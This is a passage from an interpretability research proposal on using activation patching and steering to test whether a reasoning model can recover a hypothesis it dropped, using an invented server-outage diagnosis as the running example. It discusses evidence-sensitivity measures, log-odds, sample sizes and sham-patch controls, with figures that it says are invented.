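Recording whether the model *discusses and tests B* in its text is also useful. At the lowest level, the model only mentions the certificate. A model that tests the hypothesis compares it with the log lines or names an observation that would rule it out, such as an expiry date next year. *Post-hoc Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought* uses a language model to judge whether each run's premises are true and whether the conclusion follows from them, and a judge can check the same two things here. "The certificate expired last night" is a false premise if no log line gives the date. In "The timing points to the deployment, so the certificate is to blame", the conclusion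 does not follow from the premise. The judge should not know which continuations had the patch.

Whether the model reopens the question at all is an early sign that is easier to measure. *On the Interplay between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models* (2026) measures the probability that the next token begins backtracking from a proposed answer, and whether the model ends its reasoning within the next 128 tokens. Both measures could rise or fall without any particular hypothesis coming back.

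None of these measures shows whether B responds to evidence. *Evidence sensitivity* does, by comparing the log-odds after a new clue that favours B ($e_B$) with the log-odds after a new clue that favours A ($e_A$):

$$S = L(e_B) - L(e_A)$$

If a model weighs the two causes, its verdict should shift towards the certificate after one clue and towards the deployment after the other, which makes $S$ large. If the verdict is fixed, $S$ is close to zero whichever verdict it is.

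### Supplying evidence after the patch

The proposal's central design combines two choices, whether to patch and whether the evidence supports B or A, which gives four conditions. No published experiment has applied this design to a dropped hypothesis.

1. Run the outage model to the end of sentence 15, after the commitment point but before it states its verdict.
2. Apply the patch there, or leave the run alone.
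3. Insert one new log line. In one condition it is the midnight clue from the task design, which favours B. In the other condition it shows that the machines failed one at a time, a few minutes apart, which the incident record lists for 60% of deployment outages and 10% of the others.
4. Let the model continue to a verdict, sample many continuations, and calculate $L$ in each of the four conditions.

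Neither line names a cause, and the text up to the model's next word is the same with and without the patch. The two lines should also have the same format and appear in the same place. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that placement had a large effect in the coin-tossing experiments in *Same Answer, Different Future*. When they added sixteen tosses on a new line after a record of 64, Llama-3.1-8B's prediction of the next toss followed the new tosses with a slope of 0.36, but the slope was zero when the same tosses continued the record's own line.

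The table shows three patterns that the design can distinguish. All figures are invented. Each pair gives the log-odds of B against A, first after evidence for B and then after evidence for A.

| Pattern | Without patch | $S$ | With patch | $S$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held at low weight | −1.0 / −4.5 | 3.5 | +1.0 / −2.5 | 3.5 |
| Dropped and restored | −2.9 / −3.1 | 0.2 | +1.0 / −2.5 | 3.5 |
| Answer forced | −2.9 / −3.1 | 0.2 | +1.0 / +0.8 | 0.2 |

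In the *held at low weight* pattern, the unpatched model already responds to both clues. It favours the deployment even after the midnight line, but much less strongly than after the other clue. The patch adds 2.0 to the log-odds in both conditions and leaves the sensitivity at 3.5. The model had not dropped B, and the patch only raised B's starting weight.

In the *dropped and restored* pattern, the unpatched model reaches almost the same verdict whichever line it reads. With the patch, the midnight line leads it to the certificate and the other line leads it back to the deployment. Reinstatement predicts this result. The patched model can still conclude A, but now it does so because of the evidence.

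In the *answer forced* pattern, the patched model favours the certificate after either line. The patch has replaced one fixed verdict with another.

The last two patterns have the same patched log-odds (+1.0) after evidence for B. They differ only after evidence for A, when the restored model returns to the deployment (−2.5) and the forced one does not (+0.8). An experimenter who follows the patch only with evidence for B will therefore count forced answers as successes.

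A model that had lost B could also show the *held at low weight* pattern by inferring B afresh from the midnight line. A probe for B just before that line can help distinguish the two cases.

### Why log-odds and not probabilities

Probabilities can make an unchanged sensitivity look like a restored one. The patch added exactly 2.0 to the log-odds in both conditions, raising them from −1.0 to 1.0 and from −4.5 to −2.5, so the difference between conditions stayed at 3.5. But if we ignore the disk (C), B's share rose from 27% to 73% in the first condition and from 1% to 8% in the second, which widened the gap from 26 percentage points to 65.

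The same shift in log-odds changes a probability a lot near 50% and very little near 0% or 100%. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that adding 2 to a logit can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability.

### Prior odds and evidence

Log-odds also have a simple Bayesian reading. Let $D$ be everything in the prompt before the new line, and let $e$ be the new line. If the clues are independent once the cause is fixed, Bayes' rule makes the probability of each cause $h$ proportional to $P(h \mid D)\,P(e \mid h)$. Dividing the expression for B by the one for A cancels the constant of proportionality, and taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

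$$\ln\frac{P(B \mid D,e)}{P(A \mid D,e)} = \underbrace{\ln\frac{P(B \mid D)}{P(A \mid D)}}_{\text{prior log-odds}} + \underbrace{\ln\frac{P(e \mid B)}{P(e \mid A)}}_{\text{weight of the evidence}}$$

When there are several clues, each adds its own term to the log-odds, as *Prefix-Safe Bayesian Belief Tracking for LLM Reasoning Reliability* (2026) proves for two hypotheses. In the outage example, the prior log-odds of B over A are ln(39/43), or about −0.1. The midnight line is six times as likely under B as under A, so it adds ln 6, or about 1.8, and the other line subtracts the same amount. An ideal reasoner would end at +1.7 with the midnight line and −1.9 with the other, a sensitivity of 3.6.

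The prior drops out of the sensitivity, because it is the same in both conditions. To describe a model that uses only part of the evidence, write

$$L(e) = L_0 + s\,w(e)$$

where $L_0$ is the model's starting log-odds, $w(e)$ is the weight of the evidence and $s$ is the fraction that the model uses. In the restored pattern, the patch raises $s$ from about 0.06 to nearly 1 and moves $L_0$ from −3.0 to about −0.8. In the forced pattern, it moves $L_0$ from −3.0 to +0.9 and leaves $s$ at 0.06.

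Real models may never reach an $s$ of 1. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (Imran, Kendiukhov et al., 2025) measured how a clue such as "I prefer reading social observers" changed a model's odds for one favourite author against another, and compared each change with the one implied by the model's own probabilities for the clue. The odds moved in the right direction more often than not, but too little. In the ten models for which the paper lists it, the slope of observed changes against expected ones was only 0.30 to 0.48. With slopes like these, a model that fully considers both causes of the outage would have a sensitivity of about 1.1 to 1.7, not 3.6.

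The slope came from models with at most 15 billion parameters and no instruction training, and improbable wording in the clues may explain some of the shortfall. Newer models also differ widely in how far evidence moves them. In *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026), sixteen pieces of evidence about a scientific hypothesis moved Qwen3, with reasoning mode off, about 1.0 nats towards the true outcome, and moved Claude Opus 5 about 0.3 nats.

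The experimenter should therefore compare the patched model's sensitivity with the model's own sensitivity before the commitment point. To measure the earlier value, the experimenter can insert the same two lines after sentence 9, when 30% of continuations still ended in the certificate, and compute $S$ there. If $S$ is 1.4 after sentence 9 and 0.1 after the commitment point, a patch that brings it back to 1.3 has restored almost all of the lost sensitivity.

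### Steering as a change of prior

Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, use the same sum to explain what steering does. They asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct whether it would say certain statements, for example ones typical of a narcissist. The prompt contained up to 128 earlier questions with answers that fitted the persona, and the experimenters also steered the model towards or away from it. Their formula for the log-odds that the model adopts the persona is

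$$\ln o = a\,m + b + \gamma N^{1-\alpha}$$

Here $m$ is the steering strength, $N$ is the number of examples, $b$ is the prior log-odds without steering, and $a$, $\gamma$ and $\alpha$ are further constants fitted to the data. The exponent lets each additional example count for less than the one before. The examples act as evidence, while steering shifts the prior log-odds by an amount that doesn't depend on the number of examples. Across five personas, the formula's predictions for steering strengths left out of the fit had an average correlation of 0.98 with the model's behaviour.

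If the reinstatement patch acts the same way, it can change the prior $L_0$ but not the sensitivity $s$. Adding 3.9 to both values of the unpatched pair −2.9/−3.1 gives +1.0/+0.8, the forced pattern. Adding 2.0 to −1.0/−4.5 gives +1.0/−2.5, the patched values for a hypothesis held at low weight. No constant turns −2.9/−3.1 into +1.0/−2.5. A clear rise in sensitivity would therefore show that the patch did more than shift the prior. The final answer alone could not show this.

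However, the formula may not cover such a patch. It describes two-way choices in fairly small models over a limited range of steering strengths, and outside that range the effect is no longer regular. All the evidence in the main experiments supported the persona, so they do not show how a steered model responds to evidence against it. The steering was also active the whole time the model read the examples, whereas the proposed patch ends before the new log line arrives.

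#### When new evidence cancels a patch

Li and colleagues tested one-time interventions of that kind by showing models a record of sixteen coin tosses and adding a direction for "more heads" or "fewer heads" to the states at the end of the record. They then supplied sixteen new tosses, either mostly heads or mostly tails. This is the closest published design to the one proposed here, but it concerns a proportion rather than rival explanations, and it measures predictions as probabilities.

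In Llama-3.1-8B, the intervention initially changed the prediction about as much as a real difference in the recorded tosses would have. After the new tosses, at most 12% of the intervention's change remained, compared with 42% of the change from a real difference. In Qwen3-8B, the figures were at most 24% and 43%. A neutral passage about a town library, with as many tokens as the new tosses, left the intervention's change in place in both models, so the new tosses themselves had cancelled the intervention's effect. Qwen3.8-27B kept 34% to 61% of the intervention's change, compared with 29% of the change from a real difference. Sensitivity to the new tosses stayed about the same in all three models.

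A patch to the outage model could fail in the same way. It might raise the certificate's share until the new log line arrives and then have no effect on the verdict. The four conditions would then look as if the patch had never worked. A third version of the inserted line, equally long but irrelevant to the cause, would distinguish the two cases. If the patch raises B after the irrelevant line but not after either clue, the evidence has cancelled the patch's effect.

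Li and colleagues suggest that models re-read the text each time instead of keeping a running count of their evidence, which makes an intervention easy to undo if nothing in the text supports it. If so, the outage patch should be harder to undo, because the prompt still contains the failed connections that support the certificate hypothesis.

Repeating the intervention is a poor solution. When Li and colleagues applied the direction at every position, it produced a lasting offset and reduced the model's response to evidence. In Qwen3-8B, the slope on the new tosses fell from 0.67 to 0.10, although one of the two steering signs failed their validity check. A repeated patch could therefore produce the forced pattern in a model that would have weighed the evidence after a single patch.

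### How many samples the design needs

If $n_A$ and $n_B$ continuations end in A and B, the standard error of the estimated log-odds is approximately

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n_A} + \frac{1}{n_B}}$$

The rarer answer contributes most of this sum. When B has a 5% share and A nearly all the rest, 50 samples contain 2.5 endings in B on average, and the standard error is about 0.65. With 500 samples it is about 0.2. At log-odds of −4.5, B has a share of about 1%, and 50 samples would contain no B at all more than half the time, which leaves the log-odds undefined. Adding 0.5 to both counts keeps them defined but makes the estimate depend heavily on the correction.

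The change in sensitivity combines the errors of all four conditions. For the restored pattern in the table, its standard error is about 0.36 with 500 samples per condition, so a change of 3.3 is clear. With 50 samples per condition, the standard error is about 1.1, and a model that uses only a third of the evidence would show a change no larger than this error. At 500 tokens per continuation, using 500 samples per condition takes about a million tokens per incident, not counting samples for the irrelevant line and any other donors.

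Scoring answers takes much less compute than resampling, but measuring an immediate answer may give a different result. In Llama-3.1-8B, Li and colleagues' intervention strongly changed the model's prediction of the next toss but hardly changed its stated estimate of the number of heads in the next hundred tosses. The experimenter should therefore choose the main measure in advance.

### A written reminder instead of the patch

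Another comparison replaces the patch with a written reminder in the model's reasoning, such as "Nothing so far rules out an expired certificate." The experimenter inserts the reminder after sentence 15, follows it with the same log lines, and calculates the sensitivity as before. Like any prompt that names B, the reminder cannot show that B survived, but it shows whether the model can still weigh B this late in its reasoning.

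If the reminder raises the sensitivity from 0.2 to 3.5 but the patch leaves it at 0.2, the model can use the new evidence and the problem is probably the patch, which may have the wrong content, layer or token. If neither raises it, the model's own conclusion may outweigh anything said about the certificate, or the clues may be too weak for this model. A failed patch is then weak evidence about whether B was lost. If both raise it by about the same amount, the patch has matched the reminder's effect without adding text to the prompt.

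A reminder can also force an answer. The model might treat it as a hint that the engineer wants to hear B, which would move the log-odds towards B equally after both clues. When Li and colleagues told models to assume a certain probability of heads, no model revised its estimate for the next hundred tosses when given new toss results. "Assume that the certificate may be the cause" could have a similar effect, so a plain statement that B remains possible is better. Such a statement still resembles prompting for several hypotheses, which helped some models and harmed others.

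The patch may sometimes be a stronger intervention than the reminder. *On the Interplay between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models* compares confident and uncertain sentences about a proposed answer with steering at the last token of the proposal. Steering changed the model's tendency to backtrack more reliably than the sentences did. The patch could therefore restore sensitivity where the reminder does not, if the model processes the reminder but continues the rollback anyway.

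After a few sentences, the patch can also start to work like the experimenter's reminder. If it leads the model to write "It could also be the certificate", the model can attend to that sentence at every later token, just as it could attend to the reminder. The patch still caused the reconsideration, but the written sentence may sustain it from then on. To estimate how much the sentence contributes, the experimenter can rerun patched continuations that contain one like it, keeping the text the same but removing the patch, and measure the sensitivity again.

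## What success and failure show about where the alternative was lost

One working patch shows that the outage model can still consider the certificate (B). To find where B was lost, the experimenter has to repeat the patch at different layers, tokens and moments, and compare where it works with where it fails. A patch counts as working here if it restores the model's sensitivity to evidence, because a forced answer provides no information about the loss.

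In the running example, sentence 9 discusses the certificate and the commitment point is at sentence 14. Suppose sentence 16 states the verdict, "The cause is the deployment." The table shows where each pattern suggests the alternative was lost. This mapping is a proposal that no experiment has yet validated.

| Where or when the patch works | Place of loss it favours | Main rival explanation |
|---|---|---|
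| With a donor that supplies B, but not with the run's own earlier state | The model never formed B | The early state held B at a different token |
| Only in late layers | Later layers suppressed B | The patch only selects the next words |
| At the current token, but not at earlier ones | B survives in the cache, but later tokens do not read it | The patch at the earlier tokens was too weak |
| Only at earlier tokens | The model never formed B there, or formed it weakly | An early patch has more tokens through which to spread |
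| Only before the model writes its conclusion | The conclusion outweighs B, or B was lost when the sampler picked a word | B has become too rare for the effect to show |
| Only if the experimenter also removes the written conclusion | The conclusion outweighs B | The removal makes the model start its diagnosis again |
| Nowhere | None in particular | The patch itself is at fault |

### The patterns in the outage case

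Suppose patching in the state from the full stop of sentence 9 has no effect at any layer or token, but patching in a state from a sibling run that is pursuing the certificate restores B. The sibling's success shows that the patch location works, so the model probably wrote "certificate" in sentence 9 without forming the hypothesis. Before accepting this, the experimenter should run a probe for B over every token of the sentence, in case B was present at the word "certificate" but was not carried to the full stop.

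Suppression would produce *success only in late layers*. If layers 20 to 22 suppress B, they will also suppress a copy inserted at layer 14, but not one inserted at layer 24. The pattern can also have another cause. As Heimersheim and Nanda point out, a state taken from a late layer already contains the results of the donor's earlier layers. The donor's state at layer 24 includes information that layers 14 to 23 gathered from the donor's earlier tokens. After a patch at layer 14, those layers gather information from the recipient's tokens instead, which may not support B enough. The unpatched run can help distinguish these explanations. If suppression is the cause, the logit lens should show "certificate" rising in the middle layers and falling again near the top.

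Comparing positions is informative mainly when patching works at one position and fails at another. If B is intact in the cached states of sentence 9 but later tokens don't read them, strengthening B in sentence 9 should have little effect. Copying B to the full stop of sentence 15, the point the model has reached, should bring it back.

*Success only at earlier tokens* suggests that the fault is probably in what the earlier sentence originally contained. A patch in sentence 9 can affect the diagnosis only if later tokens read that sentence, so the route from there is intact. But an early patch has an advantage if the experimenter recomputes everything after it, because B can then spread through six more sentences. To remove this advantage, the experimenter can change the cached states of sentence 9 and keep the old states everywhere else. If the patch still works, new tokens are reading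 B directly from sentence 9.

*Success only before the model writes its conclusion* has two plausible causes. A patch might work after sentence 15 and fail after sentence 16 because the verdict in sentence 16 counts against B. Or it might stop working at a single sampled word, such as "deployment" after "The most likely cause is the", where "certificate" was also quite probable. Swapping that word and resampling shows how much depended on the sampler. If "certificate" was already very improbable there, sampling didn't cause the loss of B, and the accumulated text is a better explanation.

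Identifying *success only when the written conclusion is also removed* requires comparing four conditions, with and without the patch and with and without the conclusion. Here are some invented shares for B after sentence 16, where "removed" means that later tokens cannot attend to the conclusion.

| | Conclusion kept | Conclusion removed |
|---|---|---|
| No patch | 1% | 4% |
| Patch | 2% | 35% |

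If removal alone had raised B's share to 35%, B would have been intact but outweighed. In this table neither intervention is enough by itself, so probably the conclusion outweighs B and B has also become too weak at the current token to recover without help. The disk (C) is again a useful check. If C's share rises as much as B's, the model has probably restarted its diagnosis.

When the patch works nowhere, there are at least four possible explanations. The model may have lost B, the patch may use the wrong direction, patching one layer may not be enough, or the written text may outweigh anything the patch adds. Loss of B is a better explanation when the patch comes from the run's own earlier state than when it comes from a donor that names the certificate. That donor supplies B whether or not the model had lost it, so a failure there is better evidence about the patch, or about the model's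 ability to use B, than about what survived.

### Why a working patch does not locate the loss

A patch that works at one site shows that patching the state there is sufficient to bring B back, but B may have been lost somewhere else. For example, if later layers suppressed B at sentence 13, a patch at the full stop of sentence 15 could still work, because it delivers B to a later token where nothing suppresses it.

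*Weight Patching* (2026) similarly describes activation patching as a way to find where a signal becomes causally effective, including sites that only route or combine signals. A layer that combines the evidence for all three causes could be an excellent place to insert the certificate, even if that layer was working normally.

An outside donor weakens the inference further, because it may supply information the run never had. If only outside donors work, the experimenter can conclude that the model can use B at that site, but not that the run once represented B and lost it.

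### The removal test

In the outage case, the complementary test could start from runs in which the model does return to the certificate. The experimenter removes B's trace at the suspected site and checks whether the model stops returning to the certificate.

1. Collect runs in which the model turns to the deployment, then comes back to the certificate without new evidence.
2. Cut each run just before the sentence that brings the certificate back, and sample fresh continuations. Suppose 40% of them end in B.
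3. At the suspected site, say sentence 9, change B's reading to its average in incidents where the model is not considering a certificate. Recompute the later tokens without changing their text.
4. Sample again from the same cut, and repeat with C's trace removed instead of B's.

If removing B's trace lowers B's share from 40% to 5%, but removing C's trace lowers it only to 38%, then B's return depends on what sentence 9 contains about the certificate.

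Step 2 needs fresh continuations because the experimenter chose the original runs because they all returned to B. New continuations from the same cut will return to B less often, even without the removal. If the experimenter compared the removal with the original runs, this decline would look like an effect of the removal.

Step 3 uses an average because the obvious alternatives can mislead. A state from the matched case, in which a log line shows that the certificate is valid, might carry evidence against B into the run as well as removing the trace. Setting the state to zero has another problem, which Khemais (2026), in *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations*, makes precise for an idealised model whose components simply add up. Let $\alpha_i$ be the activity of component $i$, and let $\beta_i$ be its effect on the decision per unit of activity. Patching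 and deleting the component then change the decision score by

$$\Delta_{\text{patch}} = \beta_i\,(\alpha_i^{\text{donor}} - \alpha_i^{\text{recipient}}), \qquad \Delta_{\text{delete}} = -\beta_i\,\alpha_i^{\text{recipient}}$$

Patching a component measures how its contribution differs between two runs, while deleting it measures its whole contribution in one run. For example, the failed connections in the prompt might give B 1.2 nats of support through the same component in every run. Patching that component between runs would have no effect, but deleting it would lower B's log-odds by 1.2 nats and might stop B from returning. The component would then look like the place where B is kept, although its contribution is the same in runs that drop B and runs that don't.

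Redundancy produces the opposite error. Suppose B's log-odds against A are −1.5 without any trace of B, and each of two sentences can add 2.0. With both traces, the log-odds are +2.5. Removing either one leaves +0.5, so the model still favours B. Restoring either one to a run with neither also gives +0.5, so each single patch succeeds even though each single removal fails. Khemais proves that such cases exist for two or more components. The paper's experiments use only small transformers trained on artificial tasks. It leaves a test on a real pretrained model to a companion analysis.

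Real models can also compensate during the test itself. According to Heimersheim and Nanda, earlier research found that backup components made up for about 70% of the effect of a disabled component. A trace that contributes 2.0 nats might then appear to contribute only 0.6. It therefore makes sense to remove B's trace at all suspected sites together and, if the return stops, to put the traces back one at a time.

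Sometimes the result is reversed. Removing B at the site stops the model from returning to it, but restoring B there does not bring it back in a run that has dropped it. The site is then necessary but not sufficient for the return, as in the earlier example, where the model also needs a signal that the diagnosis is still open.

Removing B at a site tests only the runs in which the model returns to B, so even when the result is clean, the other runs may have lost B at a different site. The evidence that B was lost at a particular site is strongest when restoring B there works in the runs that dropped it, removing B there stops the other runs from returning to it, and a probe finds B there only in the runs that return.

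### Steering that stops working at one word

The closest evidence on timing comes from Zur and colleagues, who steered Llama-3.2 3B towards a different answer at every token of its reasoning. They chose four questions, from three sets of maths and science problems, on which the model gave its most common answer in only four to six of ten samples.

In Zur and colleagues' main example, a book sold for 27.50 makes a 10% profit, and the model has to work out the profit or loss at a price of 25.75. The right answer is a 3% profit, but the model answered "3% loss". To build a steering vector for the right answer, they averaged the states from 500 runs that ended in it and subtracted the average from 500 runs that ended in other answers. They then added this vector from a chosen token onwards, sampled ten continuations, and measured how much the answer's share rose or fell from its usual level.

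Steering worked fairly well until the model wrote "loss" at token 114, then its success dropped abruptly to nearly zero. The outcome distribution shifted at the same token. Across the tokens of this example, steering success correlated with the answer's probability without steering (0.57, both on a logarithmic scale). The correlation averaged 0.64 over all four examples.

In the outage case, we would classify steering as successful only before the model writes its conclusion. The most natural explanation for the failure after token 114 is the text already written. Once the model has written "loss", it continues calculating a loss, and steering doesn't change that word or its cached states. The failure doesn't mean that the right answer was gone. The direction can't have been entirely wrong, because the same vector had worked a few tokens earlier, and fading is unlikely, because Zur and colleagues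 added the vector again at every new token. They steered at only one layer, so that limitation remains a possible explanation.

Part of the drop may come from the measure, though. If steering always adds 2 to an answer's log-odds, it raises a probability of 30% to 76% but a probability of 1% only to about 7%. In ten continuations, 7% will usually appear as zero or one success. For rare answers, a constant push also makes the gain proportional to the starting probability, so the two correlate positively on a logarithmic scale. The published figures therefore can't establish that the model became harder to steer. Testing that would require the log-odds from several hundred continuations on each side of the word.

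The vector may represent a stated answer more than a hypothesis under consideration. It separated the two groups of runs best near the end of the reasoning, where the answer had probably already appeared in the text.

Zur and colleagues' probes are separate evidence that Llama's states contain more than the text reveals. The probes' error stayed low in Llama's later layers, while the comparison probes' error rose in the other model's later layers. This suggests that information about other outcomes is present at many tokens, but it doesn't show that the information survives after the model commits to an outcome or that the model uses it.

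### A constraint that one model could use and another could not

*LLMs Know the Constraint But Do Not Use It* concerns information that a model seems to have but ignores. In one example, the question is whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. Many models recommend walking, even though the car has to be there. The experiment used 100 such scenarios, each with one version where the hidden constraint applies and one where it doesn't.

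A probe on the last token of the prompt distinguished the two versions with 94.5% accuracy in Qwen3-14B and 88.0% in GPT-OSS-20B. But how strongly the state pointed in the probe's direction correlated only weakly with the model's preference for the right answer (0.13 and 0.22). In Qwen3-14B, patching in the last token's state from the prompt that states the constraint raised the right answer's log-probability advantage from 1.40 to 7.78 nats. In the version without the constraint, the patch lowered the advantage by only 0.84 nats. If the patch had simply carried over the donor prompt's answer, the advantage should have fallen further, so the effect looks fairly specific. In GPT-OSS-20B, the same patch had almost no effect (−0.07 nats).

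Alternative Reinstatement interprets the null result on GPT-OSS as a routing failure, in which the constraint is present in the model but doesn't reach the decision. This is possible, but other explanations fit at least as well. Loss of the constraint is a poor explanation because the donor supplied it, and a badly chosen direction can't be responsible because the patch overwrote the entire state. GPT-OSS's accuracy was 94.1% when a sentence stated the constraint and 69.4% when a neutral sentence took its place, which suggests that the model can use the constraint when it appears in the text. A written statement changes the states of several tokens at every layer, while the patch changed one token at one layer. The simplest explanation is therefore that the patch was too small or in the wrong place.

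The choice of layer supports this. The experimenters patched GPT-OSS at layer 20 because the probe's accuracy was highest there, but it was equally high at layer 7 and at least 86% at every layer from 4 to 24, so the probe gave almost no reason to prefer one of these layers. Its accuracy at early layers also suggests that it partly detected differences in wording between the two versions, rather than the inference that the constraint applies.

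The patch result comes from comparing log-probabilities immediately after the prompt, whereas the accuracy scores come from complete responses, so a patched GPT-OSS might have changed its answer after some reasoning. The paper acknowledges that patching several layers might repair GPT-OSS. It also mentions sweeps over layers and positions, but its appendix reports no results from them.

For the outage, the contrast between the two models is a reason not to treat one null result as a diagnosis. If the patch had no effect but a written sentence about the certificate made the model sensitive to evidence again, the experimenter should try patching at more layers and tokens before concluding that the model cannot use B.

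### A detectable failure that steering did not correct

The most extensive null result is from Liu (2026), in *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering*. Liu asked Llama-3.1-8B each medical exam question ten times. If the model answered a question correctly at least six times, a long wrong answer to that question counted as "overthinking". These failures are relevant to reinstatement because the model could clearly produce the right answer, though that answer may never have been among its hypotheses in the failed run.

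A probe distinguished overthinking from other kinds of failure with 71.6% accuracy. This is less impressive than it seems, because always guessing "other" would have scored 66.7%. Weighting the two classes equally gives 62.3%, and the probe caught only about a third of the overthinking cases. (Liu's abstract calls the 71.6% balanced accuracy, but the body of the paper reports 62.3% for that measure.)

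Liu then tried 29 ways of steering the model towards correct answers on 1,273 test questions. They included differences in means, probe weights, directions from the end of the prompt, combinations of up to five directions, and steering at up to five layers at once. None reliably improved accuracy. The main targeted method changed it by −0.2 percentage points (95% interval −2.8 to +2.4), and steering along the direction common to all failures lowered it by 12.1 points. Where Liu compared individual answers, steering changed 38% to 56% of them, but new errors roughly matched or outnumbered corrections. The same software could make the model refuse more borderline requests, which suggests that a programming error did not cause the failure to improve accuracy.

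A majority vote over ten fresh samples raised accuracy by 7.4 points, so the model could often still reach the right answer from the prompt. We therefore can't conclude that the right answer had vanished from the model's states, but the vote doesn't show what survived in a particular failed run.

The direction is a more likely cause of the failure. A vector that points from overthinking towards correctness in general contains nothing about the right answer to a particular question. In the outage case, the equivalent would be a direction for "less fixated on the first cause", which contains nothing about the certificate. Liu also found that about 88% of the overthinking vector coincided with a general direction separating right from wrong answers. Removing the overthinking direction from the model's states lowered accuracy by 3.6 points, while removing random directions had almost no effect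 on average, so the direction seems to overlap with something the model needs for the task. A small trained network that could adjust its edit to each state did better, raising accuracy by 2.8 points, but it made 104 correct answers wrong while correcting 140.

Using only one layer is a weaker explanation for the failure here than in the GPT-OSS experiment. Steering three layers raised accuracy by 0.2 points, and steering five lowered it by 1.6. But these tests used the same kinds of direction at every layer, so they don't show what steering several layers could do with better content.

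The written text also can't explain everything, because Liu steered from the start of the response, before the model had written a conclusion. Steering only the first half of the response did more harm (−11 points) than steering only the second half (−7 points). In other settings, though, text can override an internal state. In *Post-hoc Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought*, on a task about spotting anachronisms, probes could predict the models' answers almost perfectly before any reasoning. Replacing the reasoning with a misleading version still reversed more than half of the correct answers in all five models.

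Another, simpler problem with Liu's test is that the overthinking failures came from fairly random sampling, while most of the steering tests used nearly deterministic sampling. Liu reports that the model answers most overthinking questions correctly with nearly deterministic sampling, so steering may have had few failures to correct. When Liu steered with the original sampling settings, accuracy fell by 6.7 points, but that test took the majority of three answers, which again hides occasional failures on questions the model usually gets right. A reinstatement experiment can avoid this by patching the particular runs that dropped B, under the sampling settings that produced them.

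## Controls for side effects

Suppose the patch passes the evidence test, so that the patched outage model names the certificate (B) after the midnight line and returns to the deployment (A) after the other line. The patch could still have worked for a reason unrelated to certificates, such as disrupting the model's conclusion so that it rereads the logs. If so, a patch without B's content should work just as well. Most of the controls are therefore *sham patches*, which match the real patch in size, place and time but lack the alternative's content.

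### General disturbance

In the easiest control to run, the experimenter saves the recipient's own state at the full stop of sentence 15 and puts it back using the same software as the real patch. With the same random seed, the model should write the same continuation, token for token. If it doesn't, the software is changing something it shouldn't, perhaps because it patches the neighbouring token or rebuilds the cache incorrectly. But rounding differences can occasionally change a sampled word even when the software is correct, so it helps to compare the next-word probabilities as well, which should agree almost exactly.

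A random vector of equal length tests whether any disturbance would do. If the real patch adds $d = \alpha P(x_{\text{donor}} - x)$ to the recipient's state, the sham adds

$$d_{\text{sham}} = \lVert d \rVert \, \frac{z}{\lVert z \rVert}$$

where $z$ is a random vector. This is an easy control to beat if every entry of $z$ is independent noise. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, the cosine between such a vector and any given direction is typically about 0.016, so the sham hardly touches anything the model uses. A tougher version takes $z$ from the difference between two ordinary states in unrelated incidents and removes any part that lies along B's direction.

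Random noise can also restore correct answers surprisingly often. In *Selection-Aware Diagnostics for Chain-of-Thought Answer Hijacking*, Tai (2026) studied arithmetic problems that Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B normally got right but answered wrongly when the prompt contained misleading material. Replacing the state at one layer, for the first generated token only, often restored the right answer. In one Llama setting, states from a clean run on the same problem recovered 63% of 30 answers, while random states of similar size recovered only 23%. In another, clean states recovered 38% of 60 answers and random states recovered 47%. That difference of −8.3 points (95% interval −21.7 to +5.0) is compatible with no difference, and Tai also found no clear advantage for clean states in one of the Qwen settings.

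This probably happened because the route to the wrong answer was fragile, and once a disturbance broke it, the model could solve the problem from the prompt. The outage model likewise still has the failed connections in its logs, so a disturbance alone might be enough to bring back the certificate hypothesis. The real patch therefore needs to raise B's share and the model's sensitivity to evidence clearly more than the sham patches do.

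One random vector is too few for this comparison. On one set of 15 problems, Tai's recovery rate ranged from 60% to 73% across three random draws. It makes sense to draw a new vector for each incident and compare the real patch with its sham on that incident. With 50 incidents and no ties, the real patch would have to beat its sham in at least 33 to reach the usual 5% significance level.

### Donors from other problems

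A donor state reflects a stage of the diagnosis as well as a topic, and any state from that stage might help a stuck model. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Sequential Activation Patching* measured such generic help on 32 short word problems with Qwen2.5-0.5B. The experimenters took the outputs of selected attention heads while the model reasoned step by step, and inserted them when the model had to answer immediately. They then measured how far the next-word probabilities still were from those after full reasoning, on a scale from 0 to about 0.69.

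| Donor | Remaining distance | Share of the answer's margin recovered |
|---|---|---|
| No patch | 0.387 | – |
| Same problem | 0.242 | 17.8% |
| Another problem | 0.259 | 9.6% |

The margin is the right answer's lead, in logits, over its strongest competitor. A donor from another problem produced 88% of the matching donor's improvement on the distance measure and 54% on the margin. Random activations did not reproduce the improvement. Most of the shift in the model's predictions therefore seems to come from something common to reasoning about any word problem, and the details of the particular problem matter more for getting the answer right.

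Tai's results are similar. On one set of Qwen problems, states from the same problem recovered 60% of answers, and states from an unrelated problem recovered 43%. Reusing a single state from one fixed problem for all the others recovered 55%, close to the 61% for matching states. Random states recovered 39%. Each comparison used about 30 problems, so the estimates of these gaps are imprecise.

For the outage, three mismatched donors would test different parts of what the patch carries.

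| Mismatched donor | What it lacks | If it works as well as the real donor |
|---|---|---|
| An incident in which the model is considering a failed router | Anything about certificates | The help is generic |
| Another incident in which the model is considering a certificate | The details of this outage | The patch supplies the general idea of an expired certificate |
| This run, at the sentence about the disk | B | Any cause from this run will do |

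The router donor is the most important of these controls, because a tie with it would undermine the whole result. A tie with the certificate donor would be less serious because B may still have come back, though the experimenter could no longer attribute that to what this particular run had computed.

The experimenter can also use the disk donor to swap the roles of B and C in a separate set of runs. If the certificate patch raises B without changing C, and an equally strong disk patch raises C without changing B, neither disturbance nor generic help can easily explain both results.

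### General doubt

A state saved while the model was still undecided probably also encodes that indecision. Inserting it could lower the model's confidence in its conclusion, so that it rereads the logs and finds the certificate there.

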